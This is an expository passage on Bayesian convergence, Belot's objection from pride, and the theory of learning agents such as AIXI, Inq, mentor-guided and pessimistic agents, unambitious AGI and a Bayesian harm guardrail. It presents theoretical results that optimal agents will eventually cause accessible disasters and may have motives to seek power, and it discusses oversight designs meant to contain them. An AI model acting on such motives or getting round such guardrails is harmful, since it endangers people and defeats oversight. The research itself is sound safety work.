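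According to *Deterministic Convergence and Strong Regularity*, Clark Glymour and John Earman, among others, object that the theorems describe how Bayesian learners believe their opinions will behave, which they consider too weak a basis for scientific objectivity. The paper then investigates when updated probabilities actually settle.

This objection no longer applies if realizability holds. By dominance, any failure to which the learner assigns probability zero then also has probability zero under the true distribution, so the learner will almost surely converge in fact, and not only in her own opinion. Without realizability, or another assumption with a similar effect, the theorem shows only that the learner is confident she will converge.

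### Belot's argument from pride

Belot (2013) argued in *Bayesian Orgulity* that this self-confidence is an objection to Bayesianism as a theory of rational belief ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). His learner sees an infinite binary sequence one symbol at a time and has to judge whether it belongs to a certain set, such as the periodic sequences. No finite amount of data can settle the question. The learner succeeds if her probability for the correct answer eventually stays above one half.

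Here is a case of this kind. An inspector tests one component a day and wants to know whether faults will eventually stop for good. She puts half her prior weight on the hypothesis that each day is a fair coin flip, under which faults almost surely never stop. The other half goes to sequences in which they do. Within that half, she gives "the last fault comes on day k" a weight of 1/2^(k+1), with day 0 standing for no faults at all, and shares it equally among the patterns that fit. If the latest fault came on day m and it is now day n, her odds that faults will eventually stop are

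2^(n − 2m) + 2^(−n − 1) to 1.

She therefore thinks this more likely than not once n reaches 2m, when the quiet period has lasted as long as everything before it. This seems sensible. She is also open-minded in Belot's sense, because whatever she has seen, some further data would bring her probability above one half and other data would bring it below.

Now suppose that the faults come on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on.

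| Day | Result | Her odds that faults will eventually stop |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Sound | 128 to 1 in favour |
| 10 | Faulty | about 680 to 1 against |
| 99 | Sound | about 6 × 10²³ to 1 in favour |
| 100 | Faulty | about 8 × 10²⁹ to 1 against |
| 999 | Sound | about 3 × 10²⁴⁰ to 1 in favour |

She never stops changing her mind, and just before each new fault she is more certain of the wrong answer than she was before the previous one. Belot says such a sequence "flummoxes" the prior. Beforehand, however, she assigns probability zero to this whole kind of failure. If each component independently has a one-half chance of being faulty, the chance of a fault on day m followed by m sound components is 1/2^(m+1). These chances add up to one half, so she expects fewer than one false all-clear after a fault in the entire future.

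By another standard, from topology, failure is typical. Suppose two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns to add any finite string. If the second player uses each turn to add sound components until the sequence has doubled in length, and then one fault, the finished sequence flummoxes the inspector whatever the first player does. Topologists call a set meagre if the second player can always keep the finished sequence out of it, so the sequences on which the inspector succeeds form a meagre set. Belot proves that, for questions of this kind, every open-minded prior succeeds only on a meagre set, and that every prior, open-minded or not, fails on infinitely many sequences. The inspector could reserve some weight for faults on the powers of ten, but then faults on the powers of eleven would flummox her.

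Belot objects to Bayesians' certainty that they will succeed, not to their failures, since similar results hold for any method of answering the question. A Bayesian learner is exactly as sure of answering this question as she is of finding the bias of a coin, which is far easier. A person might reasonably choose a prior as the best available and still think there was some chance it would fail, but a Bayesian can't coherently do both. Belot concludes that the theorems are a liability because they forbid "a reasonable epistemological modesty".

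His argument also applies to everyday forecasts. A Bayesian who forecasts the chance of snow each day is certain that her forecasts will be calibrated, meaning roughly that the average forecast matches the frequency of snow, both on days she rates snow likely and on days she rates it unlikely. On Putnam's sequence, it snows on exactly the days when she puts the chance below one half, so her forecasts are not calibrated. Belot shows that the sequences on which calibration fails are again the topologically typical ones, whether or not the prior is open-minded.

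### Is the limit the right place to look?

In 2015, Huttegger replied in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* that we can largely answer Belot's concerns by understanding convergence as a claim about learning from a large but finite number of observations. The inspector's case makes this plausible. Before she starts, she gives herself about a 0.07% chance of being on the wrong side of one half on day 20. That chance shrinks for later days but never reaches zero, so she is modest about every day on which she might have to act. She is certain only about the completed infinite sequence, which nobody will ever see.

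This reply removes much of the appearance of arrogance, but it does not answer Glymour and Earman, because the 0.07% also comes from her own prior. If the faults fall on powers of ten, she will be wrong on day 20, when ten sound days have followed the fault on day 10, and on day 99 she will give enormous odds to the wrong answer.

Huttegger (2022) later conceded more in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, accepting that some hypotheses may stay beyond the reach of any finite investigation and that standard probability theory cannot express this adequately. He proposes a nonstandard theory that can draw finer distinctions between infinite hypotheses. In a talk at the London School of Economics, he explained that a learner in this framework expects to converge only on hypotheses that finite evidence can approximate. He regards this as a refinement of the standard theorem.

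### Is topology a guide to belief?

Belot's case relies heavily on the size of the failure set. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues argue in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018) that his measure of size leads to absurd results. They take him to require that nobody give probability 1 to a meagre set. On that reading, nobody should believe a coin is fair, because anyone who does gives probability 1 to a long-run frequency of 50% heads, and the sequences with that frequency form a meagre set.

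A stricter rule, which they also find in Belot, would give every meagre set probability zero. A learner who followed it would have to be certain that the frequency of heads will swing forever between values arbitrarily close to 0% and to 100%, because the second player in the two-player game can force such swings. After 1,000 flips, she can add 99,000 tails to bring the share of heads to 1% or less, then 9.9 million heads to bring it to 99% or more, and she can do the same on every later turn. No data could change the learner's belief, so the rule, which is supposed to require modesty, makes the learner dogmatic.

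Cisewski and colleagues propose a different standard, based on Blackwell and Dubins's merging theorem, on which opinions are modest if shared evidence can bring them into agreement. This is a reasonable test of openness to evidence, but it does not guard against shared error. A second inspector who considered the same hypotheses as the first, and only weighted them differently, would make the same mistakes on the powers of ten.

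Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (2019), answer that these absurdities come from a misreading. Belot needs to claim only that rational people may doubt their success when the failure set is topologically large, not that they must. His argument survives the fair coin example, because a person may be confident about the coin and still be entitled to doubt in other cases. Nielsen and Stewart still have some sympathy for Huttegger's view that topology is irrelevant to belief. They think Belot's argument needs an account of when and why confidence should follow topological size, and that nobody has yet given one.

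### Giving up countable additivity

The convergence theorem relies on countable additivity, the rule that, for an infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of subjective Bayesianism, denied that rationality requires it. In a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number, each ticket must have probability zero, yet some ticket is certain to win. De Finetti thought a rational person could believe in such a lottery, but countable additivity rules out that belief.

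Adam Elga used this freedom in his 2016 reply to Belot. His learner believes that a coin will change its bias at some time, either from 10% heads to 90% or the reverse, and she thinks these equally likely. She assigns probability zero to each particular date for the change, as with the tickets, so she expects the change to lie ahead whatever she has seen. When she observes about 10% heads, she infers that the long-run frequency will be 90%. If the true long-run frequency is 10%, the data eventually settle near 10% and she becomes certain of the wrong answer. Elga concludes that a Bayesian who drops countable additivity can be humble about convergence.

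Cisewski and colleagues dispute his reading of the example. The learner goes wrong only after the change, and at every finite stage she gives probability zero to the change having already happened. Looking ahead, she is still practically certain that she will reach the truth. They agree that convergence can fail without countable additivity, and give a clearer case in which the coin is fair before the change and has a bias of 10% or 90% afterwards. The learner's probabilities for the two long-run frequencies then each stay at one half forever. She rightly doubts that she will succeed, but only because she has adopted beliefs that prevent her from learning anything about which frequency is correct.

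Nielsen and Stewart agree with Elga and extend his result. They prove that any prior's probabilities for finite stretches of data are compatible with giving probability 0 to every meagre set. They also construct learners who give positive probability to each of their topologically large failure sets.

Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Credences*, object to the kind of doubt that results. Suppose a learner puts 70% of her weight on an ordinary prior and 30% on one of Nielsen and Stewart's, and considers the hypothesis that the frequency of heads will swing forever between 0% and 100%. She initially gives it a probability of 30%. She is sure the data will depart from one particular sequence, and once they do, her probability for the hypothesis drops to zero and stays there. So she begins with a 30% chance of ending up certain of a falsehood. That certainty would feel and function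 exactly like certainty of a truth, and her earlier doubt has no effect on any decision she makes.

Nielsen and Stewart's other construction avoids this problem but can prevent learning. For the inspector's question, it would give "faults eventually stop" probability zero whatever the data, because the sequences in which faults stop form a meagre set.

### Sets of priors

Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, accepts Belot's argument against learners with a single prior, but argues that it does not extend straightforwardly to learners who use a set of priors. He compares such a learner to a parliament, which can have powers that no member should have alone. On his definition, the learner succeeds only if, from some time on, all the priors in the set are on the right side of one half.

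A learner might have a set of priors that each put half their weight on a fair coin and half on periodic sequences. The set includes every way of dividing the second half that gives each periodic sequence some weight. If the data are all zeros, each prior eventually assigns high probability to the sequence being periodic. But at any moment some priors in the set do not yet do so, so the learner as a whole never becomes confident and never succeeds. Each prior therefore assigns probability 1 to its own success without making the learner certain of hers. This set is too cautious to be useful, because no evidence could make the learner confident that the sequence is periodic. Weatherson therefore also requires that some possible evidence make the hypothesis highly probable under every prior in the set at once.

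### What remains disputed

The mathematics of these examples is largely undisputed, apart from the analysis of Elga's coin. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* says that most of Belot's critics have little objection to his requirement of open-mindedness and instead dispute his other assumptions. Philosophers still disagree about whether topological size should influence belief, whether a rational person may abandon countable additivity, and whether it is a fault to be certain about an infinite limit while having proper doubts about every finite stage.

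However those disputes end, a Bayesian's certainty that she will converge cannot help anyone tell a good prior from a bad one. Every countably additive Bayesian has this certainty about questions that the whole sequence of data would settle, whatever her prior. Evidence that she will converge has to come from outside her own probabilities, for example from an argument that the true process is among her hypotheses.

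## Learners that act on the world

A learner whose actions determine what it observes can stay wrong forever, even under realizability. The merging theorems cover its predictions about the results of the actions it takes, but do not limit its errors about the actions it avoids.

### A button that pays or ruins

An agent earns a reward of 0.5 each day it waits. It can also press a button, and it has two hypotheses about what the button does.

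| | If the button pays | If the button ruins |
|---|---|---|
| Wait every day | 0.5 a day | 0.5 a day |
| Press every day | 1 a day | 0 for ever, from the first press |

If we scale the value of future rewards to lie between 0 and 1, waiting forever is worth 0.5 and pressing is worth the probability that the button pays. An agent that puts this probability at 40% therefore waits. Both hypotheses predict a reward of 0.5 for a day of waiting, so the agent's posterior stays at 40% however long it waits. It predicts the reward perfectly every day, but if the button pays, it loses half of the available reward forever.

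An agent that starts at 60% presses the button on the first day. If pressing it causes ruin, the agent learns the truth immediately but can no longer use it. Researchers call a situation a trap if no later action can recover from it.

Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that traps rule out the usual performance guarantee, that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, even when the agent has only finitely many hypotheses. For example, an agent may face a button that does permanent harm in one possible world and brings lasting reward in another. The two worlds look the same until the agent presses the button, so its chance of ever pressing is the same in both. If that chance is above zero, its expected regret grows in proportion to time in the world where the button does harm. If the chance is zero, its expected regret grows in proportion to time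 in the world where the button brings reward. According to Kosoy, most methods with proven guarantees avoid the problem by assuming either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable.

### AIXI

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as an ideal agent for any task that provides observations and rewards. AIXI extends Solomonoff's mixture from sequences to environments. An environment ν assigns a probability to each possible observation and reward, given the history and the agent's latest action. AIXI's mixture ξ covers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with prior weights such as 2^(−K(ν)).

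The value of a policy π in an environment ν at step t is

V = (1/Γₜ) × the expected value of (γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …),

where each reward r lies between 0 and 1, the discount weights γ have a finite sum, and Γₜ is the sum of the weights from step t onwards. AIXI follows the policy that has the highest value under ξ.

AIXI is even harder to compute than Solomonoff's predictor. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not even limit-computable, although a version that comes within a small margin ε of the highest expected reward is.

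Solomonoff's error bound carries over to AIXI's predictions, but only along the sequence of actions and observations that actually occurs. Leike and Hutter (2015) emphasise in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI learns the value of its own policy but generally not the value of other policies.

### When a Bayesian agent stops exploring

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two standards for an agent that does not know its environment. Both use the gap between the agent's value and the best value available from its current position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap goes to zero in every environment in the class, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over all steps so far goes to zero in every such environment. A weakly optimal agent may therefore keep making serious mistakes forever, provided the share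 of its time they take up goes to zero. If the agent or environment involves chance, the convergence must hold almost surely.

The words "from its current position" matter a great deal for safety. After the button has ruined an agent, every policy is worth zero, so whatever policy the agent follows counts as optimal. Pressing the button is therefore asymptotically optimal in both worlds, while waiting fails the standard if the button gives reward. Lattimore and Hutter accept that an agent that enters an inescapable "hell" meets their definition, and say this seems unavoidable for learning where some mistakes are permanent.

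Hutter conjectured that AIXI would be weakly optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 and showed that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior can be weakly optimal in all of them. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key idea of his proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They find this somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that a Bayesian agent balances exploring against exploiting in a principled way.

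*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example of how a sensible agent comes to stop exploring. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives no reward before some unknown step i and a reward of 1 from then on. The agent assigns a prior weight of 1/2 to the hypothesis that action 1 never gives a reward, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each possible i, starting from zero. It discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

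At the start, trying action 1 is worthwhile. It pays at once with probability 25%, and if it fails the agent can return to action 0 after losing one step. The value of this plan is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

compared with 0.5 for never trying. Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that action 1 will never pay rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most

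(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455,

even if we generously assume full reward for ever in every case where action 1 might still pay. The agent never tries again. If action 1 starts to pay at step 1,000, the agent misses half of the available reward from that step on. It has made no error of calculation, because by its own probabilities more exploration would cost more than it gained.

### Priors that freeze behaviour

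A bad prior can harm an agent far more than it can harm a predictor. Changing the reference machine changes Solomonoff's error bound by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior to show that nothing comparable holds for AIXI.

Take any computable policy π, such as "always do nothing". Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary mixture ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π, and gives zero reward for ever after the first departure. The new mixture is

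ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

The prior still gives positive weight to every environment in the class, so realizability holds whichever of them is the true one. But ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything the agent sees while it follows π, so their relative weights don't change and ν keeps a posterior of 1/(1 + ε). Departing from π gets no reward under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its value is at most ε/(1 + ε). If the value of following π stays above ε, the agent never departs.

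With ε at 0.05, for instance, the agent is about 95% sure that any departure from π would end all reward. If π is to do nothing and the agent expects a value of 0.1 from it, the agent does nothing forever, even in a world where some other action would earn the maximum of 1. It never discovers its mistake, because it would have to take that other action to do so. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, extends the result to classes that do not contain the agent's own mixture, by pairing every environment with a variant that punishes departures from π.

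Leike and Hutter also deduce that for any computable policy and any margin, there is a prior over all computable environments that brings AIXI's initial value within that margin of the policy's value in every environment. With such a prior, AIXI can perform about as badly as any computable policy. They also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps, using a machine on which every program begins with an m-bit key that scrambles the meaning of the agent's actions. All keys are equally likely, so every sequence of actions leads to the same expected results, and AIXI has no reason to prefer any of them.

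These priors are artificial. Leike and Hutter call the machine behind the indifference prior unnatural, since its shortest program is longer than the agent's life, and nobody would choose so pure a dogmatic prior by accident. But it is easy to imagine a milder version, in which an agent starts out too afraid of one useful action. The older optimality results for AIXI give no protection either. One was that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, because for any policy, some environment rewards exactly what it does.

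They suggest adding a component that makes the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a framework for agents that learn alongside other agents, still describes the problem the same way and suggests Thompson sampling as a remedy.

### How much exploration optimality takes

Lattimore and Hutter work out what such a component can achieve in computable, deterministic environments. They first show that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all such environments, whatever computable discounting it uses.

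The proof starts with a world where "up" pays 0.5 and "down" pays nothing. A strongly optimal policy cannot keep playing "down" in long blocks, because each block would lower its value. So after some step T, it never again plays a block of "down" long enough to cover a quarter of the total weight it gives to future rewards. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, that is a block of 29 steps. A second world is identical until T, but there, playing such a block after T makes every later "down" pay 1. The agent behaves as it did in the first world, so it never plays the block and never gets the higher reward. Its value is at most 0.5, when at least 0.75 is available.

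No deterministic policy that a computer can run is even weakly optimal. Much as in Putnam's argument, a computable environment can run the policy and give a reward of 1 for any action except the one the policy chooses. Lattimore and Hutter, who proved this result, argue that such an environment is about as complex as the policy and that the world is not generally so hostile. But they add that if the environment is also a learning agent, the two could enter an unbounded race in complexity.

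Whether any policy can be optimal also depends on how the agent discounts future rewards. Under one discount rule, an agent at step t gives half of its total weight to rewards after step 2t, so it has to look further ahead as t grows. To rule out a hidden reward, it would repeatedly have to explore for as many steps as it has already taken. That much exploration would lower its average performance too far, so no policy is even weakly optimal.

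If the discount per step is constant, however, weak optimality is possible. Lattimore and Hutter's agent usually acts on the first environment in a fixed list that fits its history. At each step k it also starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/k, and the burst lasts about log k steps. These probabilities add up to infinity, so the agent never stops starting new bursts, and the bursts eventually become longer than any fixed planning horizon. Yet in its first million steps it starts only about 14 bursts on average, which take up fewer than 200 steps in total. The agent is incomputable, because no program can find the first environment that fits.

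Thompson sampling can handle environments that involve chance. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that hypothesis over one planning horizon, and then draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best available value goes to zero if the class of environments is countable and realizability holds. The posterior probability of the true environment does not go to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and learns what its best policy achieves. If another hypothesis wrongly predicts a better result, the agent finds the error when it draws that hypothesis and follows its policy.

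This guarantee is convergence in mean, which gives no rate and does not imply that the gap goes to zero almost surely. The agent's regret also grows more slowly than time, but only if we assume recoverability, which roughly means that the agent can make up for its mistakes.

The button violates that assumption. A Thompson sampling agent that assigns a 40% probability to the hypothesis that the button gives a reward will eventually draw that hypothesis and press the button. After ten draws, the chance that it has not yet pressed is 0.6%. If the button in fact causes ruin, the agent will almost surely be ruined, and this outcome still meets the theorem's criterion for success.

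Strong optimality remained an open problem until Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) achieved it in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* with an agent called Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner). The earlier impossibility proof does not apply to Inq because Inq acts at random. A policy that explores with probability 1/t at step t never stops exploring for good, yet its chance of exploring at any given step approaches zero, so exploration reduces expected reward by less and less.

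Exploring by the clock is not enough in general. If an opportunity appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the chances of exploring at those steps add up to just 1, so the agent may well miss every one. Inq instead explores according to how much it expects to learn. It measures this by the expected KL divergence of its current posterior from its later one. For each length m, it considers the m-step "expedition" that would teach it most, and takes the next action of that expedition with probability

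min( 1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain ),

where η is a constant. It also considers continuing expeditions that began on earlier steps. It decides afresh at every step, because an agent that committed itself to long expeditions would see its value fall each time it set out.

The theorem assumes that the true environment has positive prior weight, that the agent's planning horizon does not grow without limit, and that the prior has finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount to learn. Under these assumptions, the expected information gain and the probability of exploring both go to zero. As this happens, Inq's beliefs about every course of action within any fixed horizon become nearly correct, and its value almost surely converges to the best available.

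The theorem does not bound how quickly Inq learns, and the formula suggests that learning could be extremely slow. Inq takes each action of a ten-step expedition with a probability of at most 1/1,100, so the chance that it deliberately completes the whole expedition on a given attempt is below one in 10³⁰. Inq also does not avoid the button, because the information it could gain by pressing stays the same while it waits, and so its curiosity does not fade.

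### Why curiosity kills the cat

Pressing the button is one case of a general result that Cohen and colleagues published the following year. They proved that if an agent is strongly optimal in every computable environment, then for any event E, with probability one, either E happens or E becomes inaccessible.

An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed, computable course of action, lasting a set number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. The theorem also needs the No Heaven Assumption, that the value in the true environment never approaches its maximum of 1, because an agent that had found near-perfect reward for ever could stop exploring.

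The proof depends on showing that the agent must try every course of action infinitely often. Suppose it has followed some course of action in a recurring situation exactly seven times and will never do so again. There is a computable environment that matches the true one until the eighth attempt and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes that attempt, so it behaves identically in both environments. In the second, it misses the maximum reward every time the situation recurs, which contradicts its optimality there. The same argument works for any other finite number of attempts.

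If a course of action carries a 1% risk of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about one in 23,000, and its chance of surviving endless attempts is zero. It can survive indefinitely only if destruction becomes inaccessible to it. Cohen and colleagues regard an advanced real-world agent in that position as incapacitated, since an autopilot that cannot crash the plane has very little control over it. They concede that "incapacitated" does not suit a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself.

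A weakly optimal agent does only slightly better, because either the event happens or opportunities to cause it no longer arise with any regularity. Cohen and colleagues add that Inq, Thompson sampling and a third known agent, BayesExp, try everything even where the No Heaven Assumption fails.

Because E can be any event, the theorem implies that an asymptotically optimal agent that always has some means of causing a disaster for people will eventually cause one. This is a strong reason not to require asymptotic optimality, but it does not imply that practical systems will behave this way. The proof depends on the agent treating every computable environment as possible, including ones where jumping off a cliff for the eighth time brings endless reward. A learner that considers a narrower class of environments need not test such possibilities, but it loses the guarantee in any environment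 outside that class.

One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though he knew he might be missing something wonderful. The three likewise describe AIXI's decision to stop exploring as reasonable. On this view, Orseau's result shows what an agent gives up to stay alive more than it shows a defect in Bayesian planning. But a Bayesian planner's caution depends on its prior, and the agent that gave the button a 60% chance of producing a reward pressed it on the first day.

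### Letting a mentor explore

A mentor, such as a human expert or a trusted existing system, can supply knowledge that the agent could not safely gather for itself. Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, an agent that plans like AIXI but hands control to a mentor whenever it explores. It is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more from the mentor's next actions.

The mentor acts in the agent's place instead of watching the agent and vetoing its actions. Cohen and colleagues argue that in a complex environment, a mentor may fail to recognise that a strange sequence of actions proposed by someone else is dangerous, even though the mentor would never have produced it.

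The guarantee assumes that the true environment and the mentor's policy are both among Mentee's hypotheses, that its priors have finite entropy, and that its planning horizon is bounded. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. The mentor doesn't have to be close to optimal. In a simple simulated world with permanent mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

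When Mentee acts for itself, however, it still maximises expected reward. If it were 60% confident that the button gives reward, it could press it before the mentor had taught it anything. The guarantee would still hold, because after the resulting ruin the mentor could do no better than Mentee.

Kosoy's delegative agent is stricter. According to Cohen and colleagues, it takes an action in a state only if it has already seen the mentor take that action there. Kosoy proves a regret bound for a finite set of possible environments, each with finitely many states that the agent can observe. The bound requires that the set include the true environment and that the mentor always have some chance of choosing the best action.

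Suppose the mentor never presses a button that causes ruin, and has a 10% chance each day of pressing one that gives reward. If the button gives reward, an agent that leaves the choice to the mentor waits nine days on average before the first press, losing about 4.5 units of reward, and can then press the button itself. If the button causes ruin, the agent loses nothing by waiting. The agent's loss does not grow over time, which is much better than the unlimited regret of an agent without help.

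This result covers the whole run, including the early mistakes that asymptotic optimality ignores. But it requires states that recur and a mentor who knows enough to avoid every trap and sometimes finds the best action. Cohen and Hutter (2020) point out in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that an agent in a complex environment hardly ever meets exactly the same state twice. If the environment changes, an action that was safe for the mentor may also be dangerous later.

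### Pessimism

Cohen and Hutter design an agent for environments where states need not recur. It collects hypotheses in descending order of posterior weight until they hold more than a share β of the total. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value over this set.

Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the button pays. With β at 95%, the set contains only that hypothesis, and the agent presses. With β at 99.5%, the set must include both hypotheses, so the worst-case value of pressing is 0 and the agent waits.

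A pessimistic agent would hardly ever learn anything new on its own, so it sometimes defers to a mentor. At each step it draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor from its posteriors. It defers if the mentor's policy would beat the agent's worst-case value in that world by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero. Suppose the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, and the agent is sure that the mentor would press the button. On 99% of days the agent draws the hypothesis that the button pays, which makes the mentor's policy worth 1, compared with the agent's worst-case value of 0.5. The margin is below this difference of 0.5 a quarter of the time, so the agent defers on about one day in four.

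Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy lie in countable classes with positive prior weight, and that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some positive number. They prove that the agent's value comes to match or exceed the mentor's, and that the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. The proof uses a new version of Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, in which even the worst prediction among the hypotheses in the pessimistic set almost surely merges with the truth.

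The Probably Respecting Precedent safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. The designers first fix a complexity class of events and choose the agent's world-models to suit it. For any event in the class, they can then set β high enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never causes the event unless the mentor has already caused it. Nobody has to know how to describe the event in advance.

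The lower bound on the truth's posterior makes such a guarantee plausible. Suppose a hypothesis matches the true world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, every observation is as likely under this hypothesis as under the truth, so its posterior also stays at or above δ times its prior. If β is at least one minus that amount, the hypothesis always remains in the agent's set, and an action that is certain to cause the event has a worst-case value of zero.

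By the same calculation, if the warning hypothesis has a prior weight of one in a million and δ is 1%, β has to be 99.999999%. An agent that takes such improbable hypotheses seriously will see danger in many harmless novelties and may need its mentor for a very long time. The theorem applies to good and bad events alike, so a setting that prevents unforeseen disasters also prevents unforeseen successes, unless the mentor brings them about first. Cohen and Hutter mention an experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. They also acknowledge that the agent is intractable in general, and hope that workable approximations will preserve its properties.

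### Removing the motive to seek power

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter instead limit what the agent can gain from influencing the world. The agent works in short episodes with a human operator in a sealed room, and opening the door ends the episode. As with Mentee, a human does the exploring. The agent maximises only the current episode's reward, and nothing it causes outside the room can affect that reward before the episode ends. An agent that understood this would have no reason to seek power outside the room.

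It is difficult to ensure that the agent understands that events outside the room do not affect its reward, because a false hypothesis that says they do might still fit every reward the agent has received. The agent's prior therefore penalises hypotheses that need a lot of memory, and the theorem assumes that a hypothesis that models the outside world in this harmful way needs more memory than an equally accurate one that does not. Under this assumption, a strong enough penalty makes the probability that the agent eventually acts only on harmless hypotheses as close to 1 as we like. The assumption is plausible, because modelling more of the world generally takes more memory, but nobody has proved it. The guarantee also takes effect only after an unknown number of episodes.

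## Proven bounds for cautious prediction and imitation

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent plans for the worst case among its leading hypotheses. A designer can also put that caution into a separate guardrail that does no planning. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025), Bengio and colleagues ask whether such a guardrail can put an upper limit on an action's true probability of harm when the true theory of the world is unknown.

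They compare the problem to consulting a committee in which each member holds a different theory and one unknown member is right. The average of the members' harm estimates is too low if the correct member is one of a few who predict much more harm than the rest. The highest estimate is never too low, but on a large enough committee, every action will draw an objection from at least one member. The guardrail therefore needs a rule for deciding which members to listen to.

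Harm here is an event that either happens or doesn't, and every theory assigns it a probability for each proposed action. The system needs data that carry information about harm, but nobody has to write down a formula for it.

### A bound for independent data

When the data are independent, the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory, then uses the harm probability from the theory with the largest product. Here is an example with three theories, of which A is true.

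| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 0.50 | 4% | 0.020 |
| B | 0.30 | 1% | 0.003 |
| C | 0.20 | 30% | 0.060 |

Theory C has the largest product, so the guardrail uses an estimate of 30%. This is far above the true 4%, but overestimating is the safer error.

Bengio and colleagues prove that after some number of observations, N, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm. With independent data, the true theory eventually has the largest posterior and keeps it. If the chosen theory then gave a lower harm probability than the true theory, the product of its posterior and harm probability would also be lower, so the guardrail would not have chosen it. The same N works for every action because it depends only on the posteriors.

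Before N, the estimate can be too low. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 10% and assigns harm a probability of 6%, while a rival theory has a posterior of 90% and assigns harm 1%. Multiplying each posterior by its harm probability gives 0.006 for the true theory and 0.009 for the rival, so the guardrail adopts the rival's 1%. Since an engineer cannot tell whether the system has passed N, this bound cannot certify any particular decision. The bound also requires realizability and distinct theories, as does the consistency result it depends on.

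### Bounds for dependent data

For dependent data, the truth may never take the lead. The proofs rest instead on the floor under its posterior, which with probability at least 1 − δ never falls below δ times its prior, w. A weak bound follows in one step. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every action,

true probability of harm ≤ the largest value of (posterior × probability of harm) / (δw),

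where the maximum runs over all theories. The truth is one of these theories, and its posterior divided by δw is at least 1, so the right side is at least the truth's own harm probability.

Dividing by δw makes the bound very loose. With 1,024 equally weighted theories and δ = 0.05, it multiplies every product by 20,480. A product of 0.06 then gives an upper bound of about 1,229 on a probability, which rules out nothing. To show that an action's risk is below 1%, every theory's product would have to be below about one in two million. Even a learner certain of the truth could approve only actions about 20,000 times safer than the threshold requires.

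The stronger bound avoids this division by using only the leading theories. The guardrail ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior and keeps a running total of the posteriors. A theory belongs to the leading set if its posterior is at least α times the running total up to and including that theory, where the designer chooses α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, five theories might be treated as follows.

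| Posterior | Running total | Needed to qualify | In the set? | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.060 | Yes | 1% |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.085 | Yes | 2% |
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 | Yes | 8% |
| 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.099 | No | 40% |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.100 | No | 90% |

The guardrail uses the highest harm estimate in the set, which is 8%, compared with 4.4% for the posterior predictive. Lowering α to 0.03 admits the fourth theory and raises the estimate to 40%. At α = 0.01, all five theories qualify and the estimate is 90%. At α = 1, only the top theory counts. For any α strictly between 0 and 1, the set is finite even when the class is infinite, because each new member raises the running total by a factor of at least 1/(1 − α), and the total cannot exceed 1.

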